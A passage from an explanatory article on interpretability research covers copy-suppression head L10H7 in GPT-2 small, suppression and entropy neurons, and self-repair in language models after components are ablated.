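The QK restriction removes little of L10H7's effect, so most of that effect comes from tokens that the model is already predicting. The OV restriction removes more, probably in part because of related word forms. When L10H7 attends to "Wrap" and lowers the logit for "wrapping", the restricted version lowers only the logit for "Wrap" itself. Lowering "wrapping" would still be copy suppression in the looser, semantic sense, but the ablation removes it, so it counts as unexplained.

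### What the 76.9% does and doesn't measure

McDougall and colleagues overstate their central result when they say it shows that at least 76.9% of L10H7's role is copy suppression, because that number depends heavily on the measure.

For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. In the invented example, the restricted head lowers "love" by 15 percentage points and the real head lowers it by 23, so the restricted head scores 87% while producing only about two thirds of the effect. By the same reasoning, the 23.1% of KL divergence that the ablation leaves unexplained corresponds to a typical error of about 48% of the head's effect, since 0.48 squared is about 0.23. The restricted head reproduces the direction and much of the size of the effect, but it doesn't match the real head closely.

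Measures based on loss give different results. The restricted head preserved 82% of the average reduction in loss that L10H7 provides, but only 45% of the size of the change in loss at each prediction, regardless of direction. The head raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it, so errors can cancel in the first measure but not the second. In the 1% of predictions where the loss changed most, the second measure rose to 73.3%.

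KL divergence also gives little weight to improbable tokens. Suppose the actual next token has a probability of 0.02% with L10H7 and 0.01% without it. The head has reduced the loss by 0.69, a large amount for one prediction, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00004. The QK restriction discards many such effects because it keeps only the tokens that the model predicts most strongly. KL divergence measures how much the head changes the model's predictions as a whole, while loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next.

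McDougall and colleagues ran the same kind of ablation on every head in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%, although most of them aren't negative heads. A high score on its own is therefore only weak evidence of copy suppression. The case for L10H7 depends on both the score and the weight analysis, which shows that the head finds the predicted token and lowers its logit.

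### The unexplained part of the query

Another limitation, easy to miss given the 95.2% score, is that the ablation doesn't test how L10H7 computes its attention. It tests whether the head attends to predicted tokens by filtering the tokens it attends to, but it uses the attention weights that the real head computed.

To test this, McDougall and colleagues recalculated L10H7's attention to each earlier token using only the part of the query's input that lies along that token's unembedding direction. They left the OV part untouched, so the resulting score of only 25% is best compared with 95.2%.

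They then improved the calculation by letting the query also use the directions of related word forms, and by fitting a scaling factor and an offset for each token in the vocabulary. They ran the final test on separate text, and the score rose to 61%. A large gap remains, and the fitted values show which tokens are suppressed more but not why.

In 57 of 6,000 predictions, the KL divergence from the original model was at least 0.1. In 39 of these failures, L10H7 had attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than such words occur in ordinary text. The researchers concluded that the calculation had missed cases of copy suppression, especially for proper nouns, rather than that the head was doing an entirely different task. This is hard to reconcile with their claim in the same appendix that the 61% is clear evidence that the head has other important functions.

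Another experiment favours the first reading. The researchers measured how much attention each token kept when the query contained only the predicted-token direction, and again when it contained everything except that direction. If a separate mechanism made L10H7 attend to some tokens, those tokens should lose attention in the first test but keep it in the second. Few did, so the unknown part of the query mostly directs attention to the same tokens as the known part.

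The same thing happens in the name-completion task, where L10H7 attends to "Mary" rather than "John" mainly because of what the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 add to the stream. McDougall and colleagues split each name mover's output into a part along the unembedding direction of "Mary", which predicts "Mary", and a part at right angles to it. Surprisingly, the second part contributed slightly more to L10H7's attention to "Mary" over "John", and they could not say what that part represents.

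A stronger prediction of "Mary" is enough to make the negative heads attend more to the name, though it isn't the only influence on their attention. The researchers added varying amounts of L9H9's output to the stream from which the negative heads compute their queries, and attention to "Mary" rose with the amount. It also rose when they added only the part of that output along the unembedding direction of "Mary".

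The keys are also more complicated than the weight analysis assumes. In the 5% of predictions where L10H7 was most useful, McDougall and colleagues took the two tokens that received the most attention and restricted their keys to the effective embedding. Attention to those tokens had averaged 0.21, and it fell by a median of 0.09. With a more realistic version, which let later layers process each token but hid the rest of the text from it, the drop was 0.06. L10H7 therefore uses some information about an earlier token beyond which word it is.

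For these reasons, the account is better at predicting which token the head will lower than how much the head will lower it. The paper says that it does not explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it is. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", someone who knew the mechanism could say that L10H7 would lower the logit for "love" if it acted, but not whether it would do so by 0.2 or by 2.

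### The 2024 version and later tests

The 2024 version kept the main scores and the list of limitations but changed the emphasis. The original subtitle referred to a comprehensive understanding of "an attention head", while the new one refers to "a motif in language model attention heads". The researchers moved evidence from other models and from repeated random sequences into the main text, and added tests on larger models. They did not make similar progress on the query, so the mechanism remains best established for the single head in GPT-2 small.

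*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also picked out L10H7, using a different method. It used trained dictionaries to break the combined output of each attention layer into features. In layer 10 it found features that suppress tokens, and L10H7 contributed most to them. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent replication, but it is still useful because the method started from the whole layer's output rather than a hypothesis about one head.

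*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) lists copy-suppression heads among the field's early findings and warns that the evidence researchers usually combine to assign roles to heads can lead to confident but misleading conclusions. A common mistake is naming a head after its effect on a narrow set of prompts. The study of L10H7 guards against this by covering the whole vocabulary and a broad sample of web text. Experiments on facts and falsehoods show how easily researchers can make this mistake with the same head.

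### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies?

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies how models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. One prompt reads "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" or recall "English". *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that several heads in GPT-2 small, including the three name movers, strongly favour the copied answer. L10H7 and the other negative name mover, L11H10, favour the fact and account for 33% and 37% of the total direct effect in that direction, respectively.

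One appealing interpretation of these results is that some heads help preserve the model's factual knowledge when the prompt contradicts it. Ortu and colleagues called the heads that favour the fact "factual recall heads", although they attributed the effect to suppression of the copied falsehood. They also found that multiplying these heads' attention to the false answer increased how often GPT-2 gave the fact, to as much as about half of cases.

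A head that suppresses falsehoods and a head that suppresses copies would behave identically on these prompts, because the copied answer is always false. Campregher, Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025). They first reproduced the main result. The best multiplier was 10 rather than 5, though 5 worked almost as well. Modifying randomly chosen heads did not produce the same trend.

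They also replaced "Redefine" with other openings, such as "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true". The important heads in GPT-2 still favoured the same answer, and the strength of their effect changed only to a limited extent. If these heads were judging whether to believe the prompt, one might expect the wording to affect them more. But GPT-2 small is poor at following instructions, so this result alone doesn't rule out that explanation.

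Campregher and colleagues put a true statement in the prompt to test whether the heads suppress falsehoods or copying in general. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should leave a correct answer alone. They found that strengthening the heads could inhibit correct facts too, and concluded that the heads perform general copy suppression. The effect also varied with the subject of the question, especially in larger models, so a complete account would need to explain why some kinds of token are suppressed more than others.

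L10H7 lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers have copied from the text, both in the name-completion task, where this seems to work against the correct answer, and in the "Indonesian" example, where it seems to help. The head responds to the model's current prediction. If earlier layers predict "love" or "Mary", it attends to that word in the text and lowers its logit. It has no access to the actual next word, and nothing in its known mechanism compares the prediction with a fact or a goal.

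## Why suppression lowers prediction error, and how widespread it is

L10H7 has no access to the correct next word, so it sometimes lowers that word's logit. Training still favours such a head if it reduces the loss on average. For example, suppose a model with a three-word vocabulary is continuing "All's fair in love and". Using invented numbers, earlier layers have given "love" a logit of 4, "war" 3 and "peace" 1, and a head then subtracts 2 from "love".

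| | love | war | peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the head | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% |
| Loss if this word comes next | 0.35 | 1.35 | 3.35 |
| Probability with the head | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| Loss if this word comes next | 1.41 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

The head reduces the loss by 0.94 if the next word is "war" and increases it by 1.06 if the next word is "love". The subtraction therefore lowers the average loss whenever "love" is the next word less than about 47% of the time. Including "peace" doesn't change this threshold, because the loss for "peace" also falls by 0.94.

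A smaller subtraction would help even more often. As a token's logit rises, the average loss changes at a rate of p − q, where p is the probability the model gives the token and q is how often the token actually comes next in such cases. Lowering the logit reduces the loss while p is greater than q, so the best subtraction makes them equal. If "love" is right 40% of the time, the best subtraction is about 1.28, which lowers the average loss by 0.20. Subtracting 2 is too much but still lowers it by 0.14.

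The same rule explains why training produces heads that copy. Words that have appeared in a text are likely to appear again, so a model that never copied would give them too little probability. Once several heads copy the same word, the model may give it too much, and a head that lowers that probability becomes useful.

It is less obvious why training doesn't just weaken the copying heads. One plausible reason is that a copying head acts before the later layers have added their outputs. L10H7, in the second-to-last layer, reads the combined prediction and can subtract more when the copied word is predicted more strongly. McDougall and colleagues say in *Copy Suppression* that they don't know why such heads form, but they offer three theories.

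### Overconfidence, copying or shared embeddings

One theory is that negative heads keep the model from becoming overconfident, much as Wang and colleagues had speculated about hedging. To test this, McDougall and colleagues measured how each head's direct effect changes the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. In the "love" and "war" example, the subtraction raises entropy from 0.71 to 0.83. Most heads in GPT-2 small lower entropy, as expected of parts that help narrow down the next word. L10H7 raises it and stands out more than any other head, and two other negative heads, L11H10 and L8H10, also stand out.

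The researchers then measured calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match the frequency with which its predictions come true. Their overconfidence score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for one that is always certain. L10H7 lowered the score, while most heads raised it. They also write that removing L10H7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. This conflicts with their measurement, because removing a head that lowers overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The sentence probably has the comparison backwards, so the measured direction is safer to rely on.

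These results fit the theory, but McDougall and colleagues caution that they may be incidental. A head that formed for some other reason would also raise entropy if it lowered the model's leading predictions. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain why L10H7 targets words that have already appeared in the text.

The second theory does explain this. The theory is that early heads learn to copy words indiscriminately and negative heads form to correct their mistakes, such as "love and love". The main way to test it is to look at when the two kinds of head appear during training.

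The third theory is that negative heads may cancel GPT-2's initial tendency to repeat the current word. This tendency arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. At "and", for example, the residual stream starts out as the embedding of "and", and multiplying that vector by the same matrix gives "and" a high logit.

McDougall and colleagues found their strongest negative heads in GPT-2 small and in Stanford University's retrained versions of GPT-2, which supports this theory because all of these models share the matrix. But the 2023 version of *Copy Suppression* reports weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which have separate matrices, so sharing isn't necessary, though it might make the heads stronger. Pythia's developers also trained the models without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout isn't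 necessary either. Because the models differ in both respects, the comparison can't show which one explains the difference in strength.

L10H7's failure to suppress many function words fits all three theories equally well. These words have short unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small, which may make the model's predictions of them less confident and weakens its tendency to repeat them. A function word's appearance in a text also does little to predict whether it will appear again, so there is less copying to correct.

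The theories could also each be right about a different stage of training. McDougall and colleagues point out that the reason a head forms may not be the main way it reduces loss in the finished model. For example, L10H7's suppression of related word forms could have developed after the head formed.

### When suppression appears during training

Training checkpoints of the Pythia models can be used to test the copying theory. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the heads involved in the name-completion task in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Copy-suppression heads appeared over the same period, though their speed of emergence and strength varied.

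This is what the copying theory predicts, but the timing is too coarse to show which came first. Dahiya and Blondin looked more closely at the period when Pythia 160M tends to choose the repeated, wrong name. They identified the head that does most to suppress that name in the finished model, L8H9, and traced it back through training:

| Training step | Tokens seen | Attention to the repeated name | Output along that name's unembedding direction |
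|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 4 billion | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | about 6 billion | 85% | −1.3 |
| 143,000 | about 300 billion | 93% | −6.2 |

The copying heads were already active at step 2,000, and L8H9 became active within the next 1,000 steps. The corresponding head in Pythia 410M went from 6% attention at its worst point to 72% at the next checkpoint.

Two independently trained GPT-2 models developed in a similar order. Dahiya and Blondin found that, at training step 1,500, replacing information about the repetition with information from a prompt in which no name repeated raised the logit difference by 1.1 in one model and 1.5 in the other. Replacing the head that later became suppressing made almost no difference at that step, but by the end of training, replacing it lowered the logit difference by 1.9 and 1.5, respectively.

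These results favour the copying theory over the overconfidence theory, at least for this task. When Pythia 160M was performing worst, it gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%, against 1.2% for the right one. Suppression then grew quickly, even though the model was too uncertain on these prompts for the penalty for near-certain mistakes to matter much. But the model may have been much more confident on other text in its training data, so these results don't rule out overconfidence as a cause.

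Dahiya and Blondin don't explain why copying develops first. Suppression might become useful only once the model has learned to copy, or the order might come from the training data. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes too. The study also doesn't establish whether L8H9 responds to the model's prediction, as L10H7 does, or to the repetition itself.

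### Negative heads in other models

Heads that mainly lower confidence seem to be rare. McDougall and colleagues say so in their glossary, reasoning that most attention heads copy tokens positively. Three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads stand out in the entropy results. The 2023 paper also tested whether each of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium attends to the predicted token. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most opposed the right name in the name-completion task.

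Negative heads can also help with that task, as L19H1 does in GPT-2 medium. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads improve performance by reducing the model's prediction of the wrong name. Earlier components predict both names strongly, and the suppressing heads act most on the name that appears more often.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described another group of negative heads, now called anti-induction heads. These do the opposite of induction heads, lowering the logit of the token that would continue a pattern in repeated text. McDougall and colleagues suspected that anti-induction heads were copy-suppression heads reacting to the induction heads' prediction. They scored heads from several model families on repeated random tokens and on the name task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked highest on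 each.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because it includes only heads with two positive scores. A second comparison used ordinary web text instead of the name task. There was substantial overlap between the heads that suppress copies in each setting, but some heads suppress copies in only one.

Studies also use the term "anti-induction" in different ways. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses it for a head's attention from a token to an earlier copy of the same token. A head could score highly on this measure without lowering any logit, so the results can't be combined with those for negative heads.

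Copy-suppression heads are harder to identify in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found them in Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but the heads' direct effects were much smaller than in GPT-2. The researchers suggest that models with more heads spread copy suppression among them. On the name task, the Llama models' heads didn't divide into positive and negative groups.

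Suppression itself remains important in models of this size. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the cases where all three answers were correct, they found that the models promote all three at every step and then suppress the ones they have already given.

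Suppression starts around layer 28 of 32. Attention layers attend to the earlier answers and reduce their logits, and MLP layers reduce them further. When the model is about to name its third city, for example, it promotes the first two again before suppressing them. This lets the model use the same recall process at each step and handle repetition separately. The late attention layers also promote new answers while they suppress old ones, so labeling a whole layer negative would be misleading.

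### Neurons that lower confidence

MLP layers contain several kinds of inhibitory neurons. *Copy Suppression* credits two earlier studies from 2023, by Bills and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues, with finding neurons that suppress tokens. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, then looked systematically for such neurons in five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in random seed.

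Each of these models has 98,304 neurons. The researchers compared the vector that each neuron writes with the unembedding direction of every token. Most neurons have effects spread over the whole vocabulary. A suppression neuron has little effect on most tokens but strongly lowers the logits of a related group, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A prediction neuron instead raises the logits of a related group, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years.

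Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onward. Near the very end, the balance shifted suddenly toward suppression neurons. All five models showed this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that late MLP layers first build up predictions and then adjust them by suppression.

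These neurons are active far more often when the next token does belong to the group they suppress, which could easily look like sabotage. A neuron that lowers years, for instance, is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it becomes active when a year is plausible but not certain. Other neurons raise years in the same places, and the combined estimate may be more accurate than any single neuron's contribution. One would expect this pattern from any component that corrects strong predictions, since strong predictions are usually more likely to be right.

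Entropy neurons lower confidence in a different way. They write mostly along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they barely affect any logit directly. But their output makes the residual stream larger, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits toward one another. If the logits for "love", "war" and "peace" halved from 4, 3 and 1 to 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the probability of "love" would drop from 70.5% to 54.7%, but the three words would stay in the same order.

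Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this mechanism by ablating neurons in GPT-2 small, both with the normalisation free to respond and with it held fixed. The normalisation's response made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but a large one for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect, measured with the normalisation fixed, was only a small fraction of the total. The researchers also found entropy neurons in models from several developers, including Llama-2 7B.

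The strongest evidence that these neurons limit the model's confidence comes from repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model became much more confident during the repetition, and the activity of several entropy neurons changed. When the researchers capped the activity of one of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer, at its average from the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads brought this neuron's activity close to its earlier level. The heads that make the model confident about repeated text therefore also help activate a neuron that limits that confidence.

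On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right and prevented large losses when the model gave a wrong token high probability. In one example, the model gave high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", which was incorrect, and the neuron reduced the loss. Negative heads can do something similar for copied words, but GPT-2 small also has these more general ways to lower confidence, which weakens the case that overconfidence fully explains L10H7.

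Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that shift predictions toward or away from the token frequencies in the training data. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to those frequencies, because the model otherwise gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies.

Other neurons inhibit attention heads. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of a text when their function isn't needed. In one GPT-2 medium model, the vector that a typical head reads from that token is about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to the first token has very little output. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that reduces the output of head L5H0 by increasing its attention to the first token.

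Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, shows signs of similar inhibition. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it often saw late features in the model that reduce confidence in a prediction. But it gave no measured frequency, and the behaviours that researchers choose to study may not be typical.

### Why it is hard to count inhibition

Counting every negative contribution to a logit would greatly overstate how common inhibition is, partly because the sign depends on the baseline. For example, when the baseline is a single rival token, a head that has nothing to do with choosing between "Mary" and "John" will still tend to favour one of them slightly. If all 144 heads in GPT-2 small were like this, about 72 would favour the rival by chance and count as negative.

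Overlap between directions creates many more accidental negatives. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so the tokens' unembedding directions can't all be at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036, positive or negative. Suppose a head raises the logit for "war" by 10 by writing along that token's direction, and all the other directions are random and equally long. The head would also change most other logits by a few tenths and lower about 25,000 of them, but it would make little sense to say that it inhibits all those tokens. Real unembedding directions aren't random, so some of the accidental effects are much larger.

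Counting the heads that sometimes make predictions worse doesn't show how widespread suppression is either, because such errors are a normal result of acting on incomplete information. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. One of them, L9H5, harms most predictions, even though its average effect is beneficial.

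A count of negative contributions would also miss some inhibition. Entropy neurons lower confidence almost entirely through normalisation, so they barely show up in measurements of direct effects. A neuron that switches off a head, or a head that steers another head's attention away from a name, may not lower any logit directly.

A sound count would therefore need to:

- state the baseline and the smallest effect that counts;
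- compare the result with the number of negative effects expected by chance;
- show that the inhibition depends on its target, so that it weakens when the target is weaker;
- use a broad sample of ordinary text instead of a single task.

The research on L10H7 meets much of this standard for one head. The search for suppression neurons covers whole models, but it relies on the neurons' weights, which don't show how often each neuron is active or how much its activity matters.

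The closest we have to a reliable measure of how common suppression is across a whole model comes from *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. If the two outputs were equally long, the second layer would cancel a fifth of the first layer's output.

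In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the similarities formed two groups, one around −0.2 and the other around +0.1. Patrawala and colleagues set their threshold between them, at −0.1, and counted every pair of neighbouring layers below it as a correction. Out of 31 pairs, the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6 corrections and a line break averaged 12.4. Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had more corrections than ordinary words, perhaps because their meaning depends more on the surrounding text.

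The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. For random vectors of this size, a similarity of −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. When the researchers instead drew pairs independently from the two layers' real outputs, a typical correction was still about three standard deviations from the mean. The pattern was absent early in the training of the OLMo 7B model and had begun to appear about a fifth of the way through. When the researchers changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction in response.

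This count doesn't measure how much of a model's computation is inhibitory. It covers only neighbouring layers and treats each layer as a whole, so it misses inhibition within a layer or across several layers. A layer can also reverse part of an earlier output without lowering the logit of any particular word. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where copy suppression is best documented, so the pattern and copy suppression must be at least partly separate. There seems to be no comparable count for individual heads, neurons or features in a large model.

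## The Hydra effect and backup heads after a component is removed

Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because backup name movers take over. This surprised Wang and colleagues, who found the backups by repeating path patching on the altered model. They picked out eight heads that had no other known role in the circuit.

The eight heads don't all behave alike in the intact model. Four attend to names and copy them much as the name movers do. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, and one attends more to the first "John". The eighth attends to the second "John", and the paper is inconsistent about whether it copies that name or lowers its logit.

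The negative name movers' effect on the logit difference also became less negative, and L10H7's became positive. The model therefore recovered both because some heads added more support for "Mary" and because others subtracted less.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout was responsible for the backup heads. A model that relied on only a few heads would do badly whenever dropout disrupted them, so training might favour models with substitutes. The researchers did not test this idea, and wrote that it was unclear why or how the model compensated.

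### Removing layers from a model trained without dropout

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar compensation in a much larger model, which had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers and followed the design of the company's Chinchilla models. It was trained without dropout or any related method that skips whole layers at random.

The researchers used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt gives the name Honus Wagner and the words "professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they computed the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the logit of the model's top prediction. They then ablated one layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and computed the direct effects again. Information only flows forward through the layers, so any change in the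 other layers' direct effects had to come from later layers reacting to the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. If an attention layer adds 3 to the logit for "baseball", ablating it removes that 3 and should also harm any later layers that use its output, so the logit should fall by 3 or more.

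The later layers reacted in two ways. In one, a later attention layer compensated for the ablated one. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off. They acknowledged that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one layer's contribution grows and it doesn't fully make up for the loss.

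The other reaction came from late MLP layers, which lowered the top token's logit less than they normally do. McGrath and colleagues interpreted this as erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote, so the MLP layers have less to cancel when the attention layer writes less.

These measurements cover only each layer's direct contribution to the logit. Attention layer 18 may also have produced information that other layers use, and the experiment doesn't show whether layer 20 replaced that too.

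### How much of the loss later layers restore

To measure compensation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. For each ablated attention layer, they then fitted a straight line relating this sum to the layer's original direct effect across prompts.

The slope of the line estimates what fraction of the lost logit later layers restore, while the variance explained measures how closely the individual cases follow that line. Suppose later layers always restored exactly 70% of the loss. They would restore 1.4 after the removal of a component with a direct effect of 2, and 2.1 if the direct effect were 3. The line would explain 100% of the variance, even though 30% of the loss was never restored.

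In the Chinchilla-type model, the variance explained peaked at layer 23, at 92%. The slope was less than 1 at every layer after layer 13. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was weak for the earliest layers, which have almost no direct effect to replace, and for the last layers, which have few layers after them to compensate.

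The source of the compensation also changed with depth. Later attention layers contributed considerably more when the ablated layer was early in the network. By layer 22 the response of the MLP layers was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. The paper attributes the 92% at layer 23 to the Hydra effect, but that number mostly reflects this reduced erasure rather than attention layers taking over from one another.

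### Erasure and spare parts

McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to show that an ablation can leave the output unchanged for two very different reasons. With slightly different letters from theirs, the model is:

y = w + f(w, u)

Here u is the input, w is what the first component writes, f is what the second component adds in response, and y is the output. Normally w = u, and ablating the first component sets w to 0. The second component can follow either of these rules:

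- **Erasure:** f = −w
- **Self-repair:** f = 0 if w = u, and f = u otherwise

If u is 4, the results are:

| | First component (w) | Second component (f) | Output (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Erasure, first component ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Self-repair, first component ablated | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Under both rules, the first component has a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of 0, and ablating it raises the second component's contribution by 4. Before the ablation, the second component contributes −4 under erasure, so it inhibits the output. Under self-repair, it contributes nothing until the first component is ablated, and it never lowers the output.

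Compensation is usually partial in real models, but the same ambiguity remains. In Rushing and Nanda's example of erasure, the second component cancels 70% of what the first one writes. With the numbers above, the output is 4 − 2.8 = 1.2, and ablating the first component lowers it to 0. If a backup component instead replaced 70% of the loss, the output would fall from 4 to 2.8. The output drops by 1.2 in both cases, so the 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured doesn't by itself distinguish the two mechanisms. However, they also found that the late MLP layers were lowering the top token's logit before the ablation, which fits erasure.

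Something has to keep a backup component idle while the first component works. In a transformer, this could be a signal that the first component writes. That would be inhibition in the broad sense, because one component's activity would lower another's, but both components would support the same answer.

Patrawala and colleagues found erasure in intact models that closely resembles the toy rule. They estimated how a layer of Llama 3.1 8B responds to small changes in the previous layer's output. When the later layer was partly reversing the earlier one, it wrote about −1 unit for every unit the earlier layer wrote in many of the strongest directions of that output, as in f = −w. It reinforced other directions by about half a unit, so the cancellation was selective. MLP layers seemed to do most of the cancelling, as in the Chinchilla-type model.

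Patrawala and colleagues also hid the earlier layer's output from the next layer. In some cases, especially early in the network, the next layer stopped opposing that output and began writing in a similar direction. The same layer can therefore appear to erase an earlier layer's output in the intact model and to replace it after an intervention. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the reversal might be a separate effect.

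### Is dropout the cause?

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, and the Pythia models, also trained without it, show self-repair as well. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues write that their results disprove the dropout hypothesis, but GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which may have contributed to that model's backup heads. The most direct test would be to train GPT-2 with and without dropout and compare the results.

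Dropout might even discourage some kinds of compensation. Microsoft's Phi models and GPT-2 both lacked the pattern of layers reversing their neighbours, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link this to the use of dropout in both. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two model families, which may share other features.

If dropout isn't the cause, it is puzzling that models compensate at all, because nobody removes layers in normal use and parameters that protect against this seem wasted. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training sometimes breaks components, a "natural dropout" that would make it useful for other components to take over.

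Rushing and Nanda discuss what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, which could explain self-repair without any damage during training. It holds that many layers update a draft prediction in the residual stream to reduce its remaining error. In the name-completion task, several heads might be able to copy "Mary". The first to do so would also write a signal that the name had been copied, and this signal would keep later heads from copying it. If an experimenter ablated the first head, the signal would be missing and the later heads would copy the name.

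Two observations about GPT-2's backup name movers support this idea. On more varied text, they sometimes copy names even when the model is intact. They also began copying names in the name-completion task when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read. This suggests that both sets of heads respond to the same cue. But the intervention is equivalent to removing everything between the two sets, so it doesn't identify which component normally stops the backups from copying names.

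The backup heads would then be backups only in this task and have other functions in other tasks. Rushing and Nanda present the hypothesis as speculative and give evidence against it. For example, the S-inhibition heads are part of a circuit with several steps, which would be hard for heads in other layers to duplicate.

### Ordinary text and larger models

The early evidence came from name completion and factual recall, so the compensation could have been specific to those tasks. Rushing and Nanda looked for it in ordinary text by ablating individual heads in models from several families. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. They measured each head on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, they found that components after the ablated head partly made up for its loss.

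The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes there was almost no compensation, and sometimes the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the effect barely predicted how far the logit would fall. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably doesn't have a single clear explanation.

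Larger models may also repair less of the same damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the name-completion task. In each model, they ablated heads that retrieve the correct name until the removed heads' direct effects added up to 0.5 logits. Later components restored about 0.55 logits in the smallest model, which put the correct name slightly further ahead than before the ablation, but only about 0.12 in the largest.

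The large models still had backup heads. In another test on the 12-billion-parameter model, the direct effects of the remaining attention heads (excluding the copy-suppression heads) rose by a total of only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues kept the heads that had responded most helpfully from changing their output, the correct name's lead shrank by a further 0.30 logits. Other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the help, though the researchers haven't tested this. In this model, 34 heads accounted for 90% of the helpful changes, compared with a single head in the 1-billion-parameter model.

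These results make it hard to give one number for self-repair. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, later components restored about a third of the loss, compared with about 70% in the Chinchilla-type model of nearly the same size. But the studies used different tasks and kinds of ablation, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so the difference may have little to do with the models.

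Gupta and colleagues also found compensation for damage less drastic than ablation. They stored the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in the smallest Pythia model at very low precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' combined direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54. This kind of damage is closer than ablation to what might happen in practice, since companies store weights at lower precision to make models cheaper to run, though usually with more care.

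### Are the backup heads really idle?

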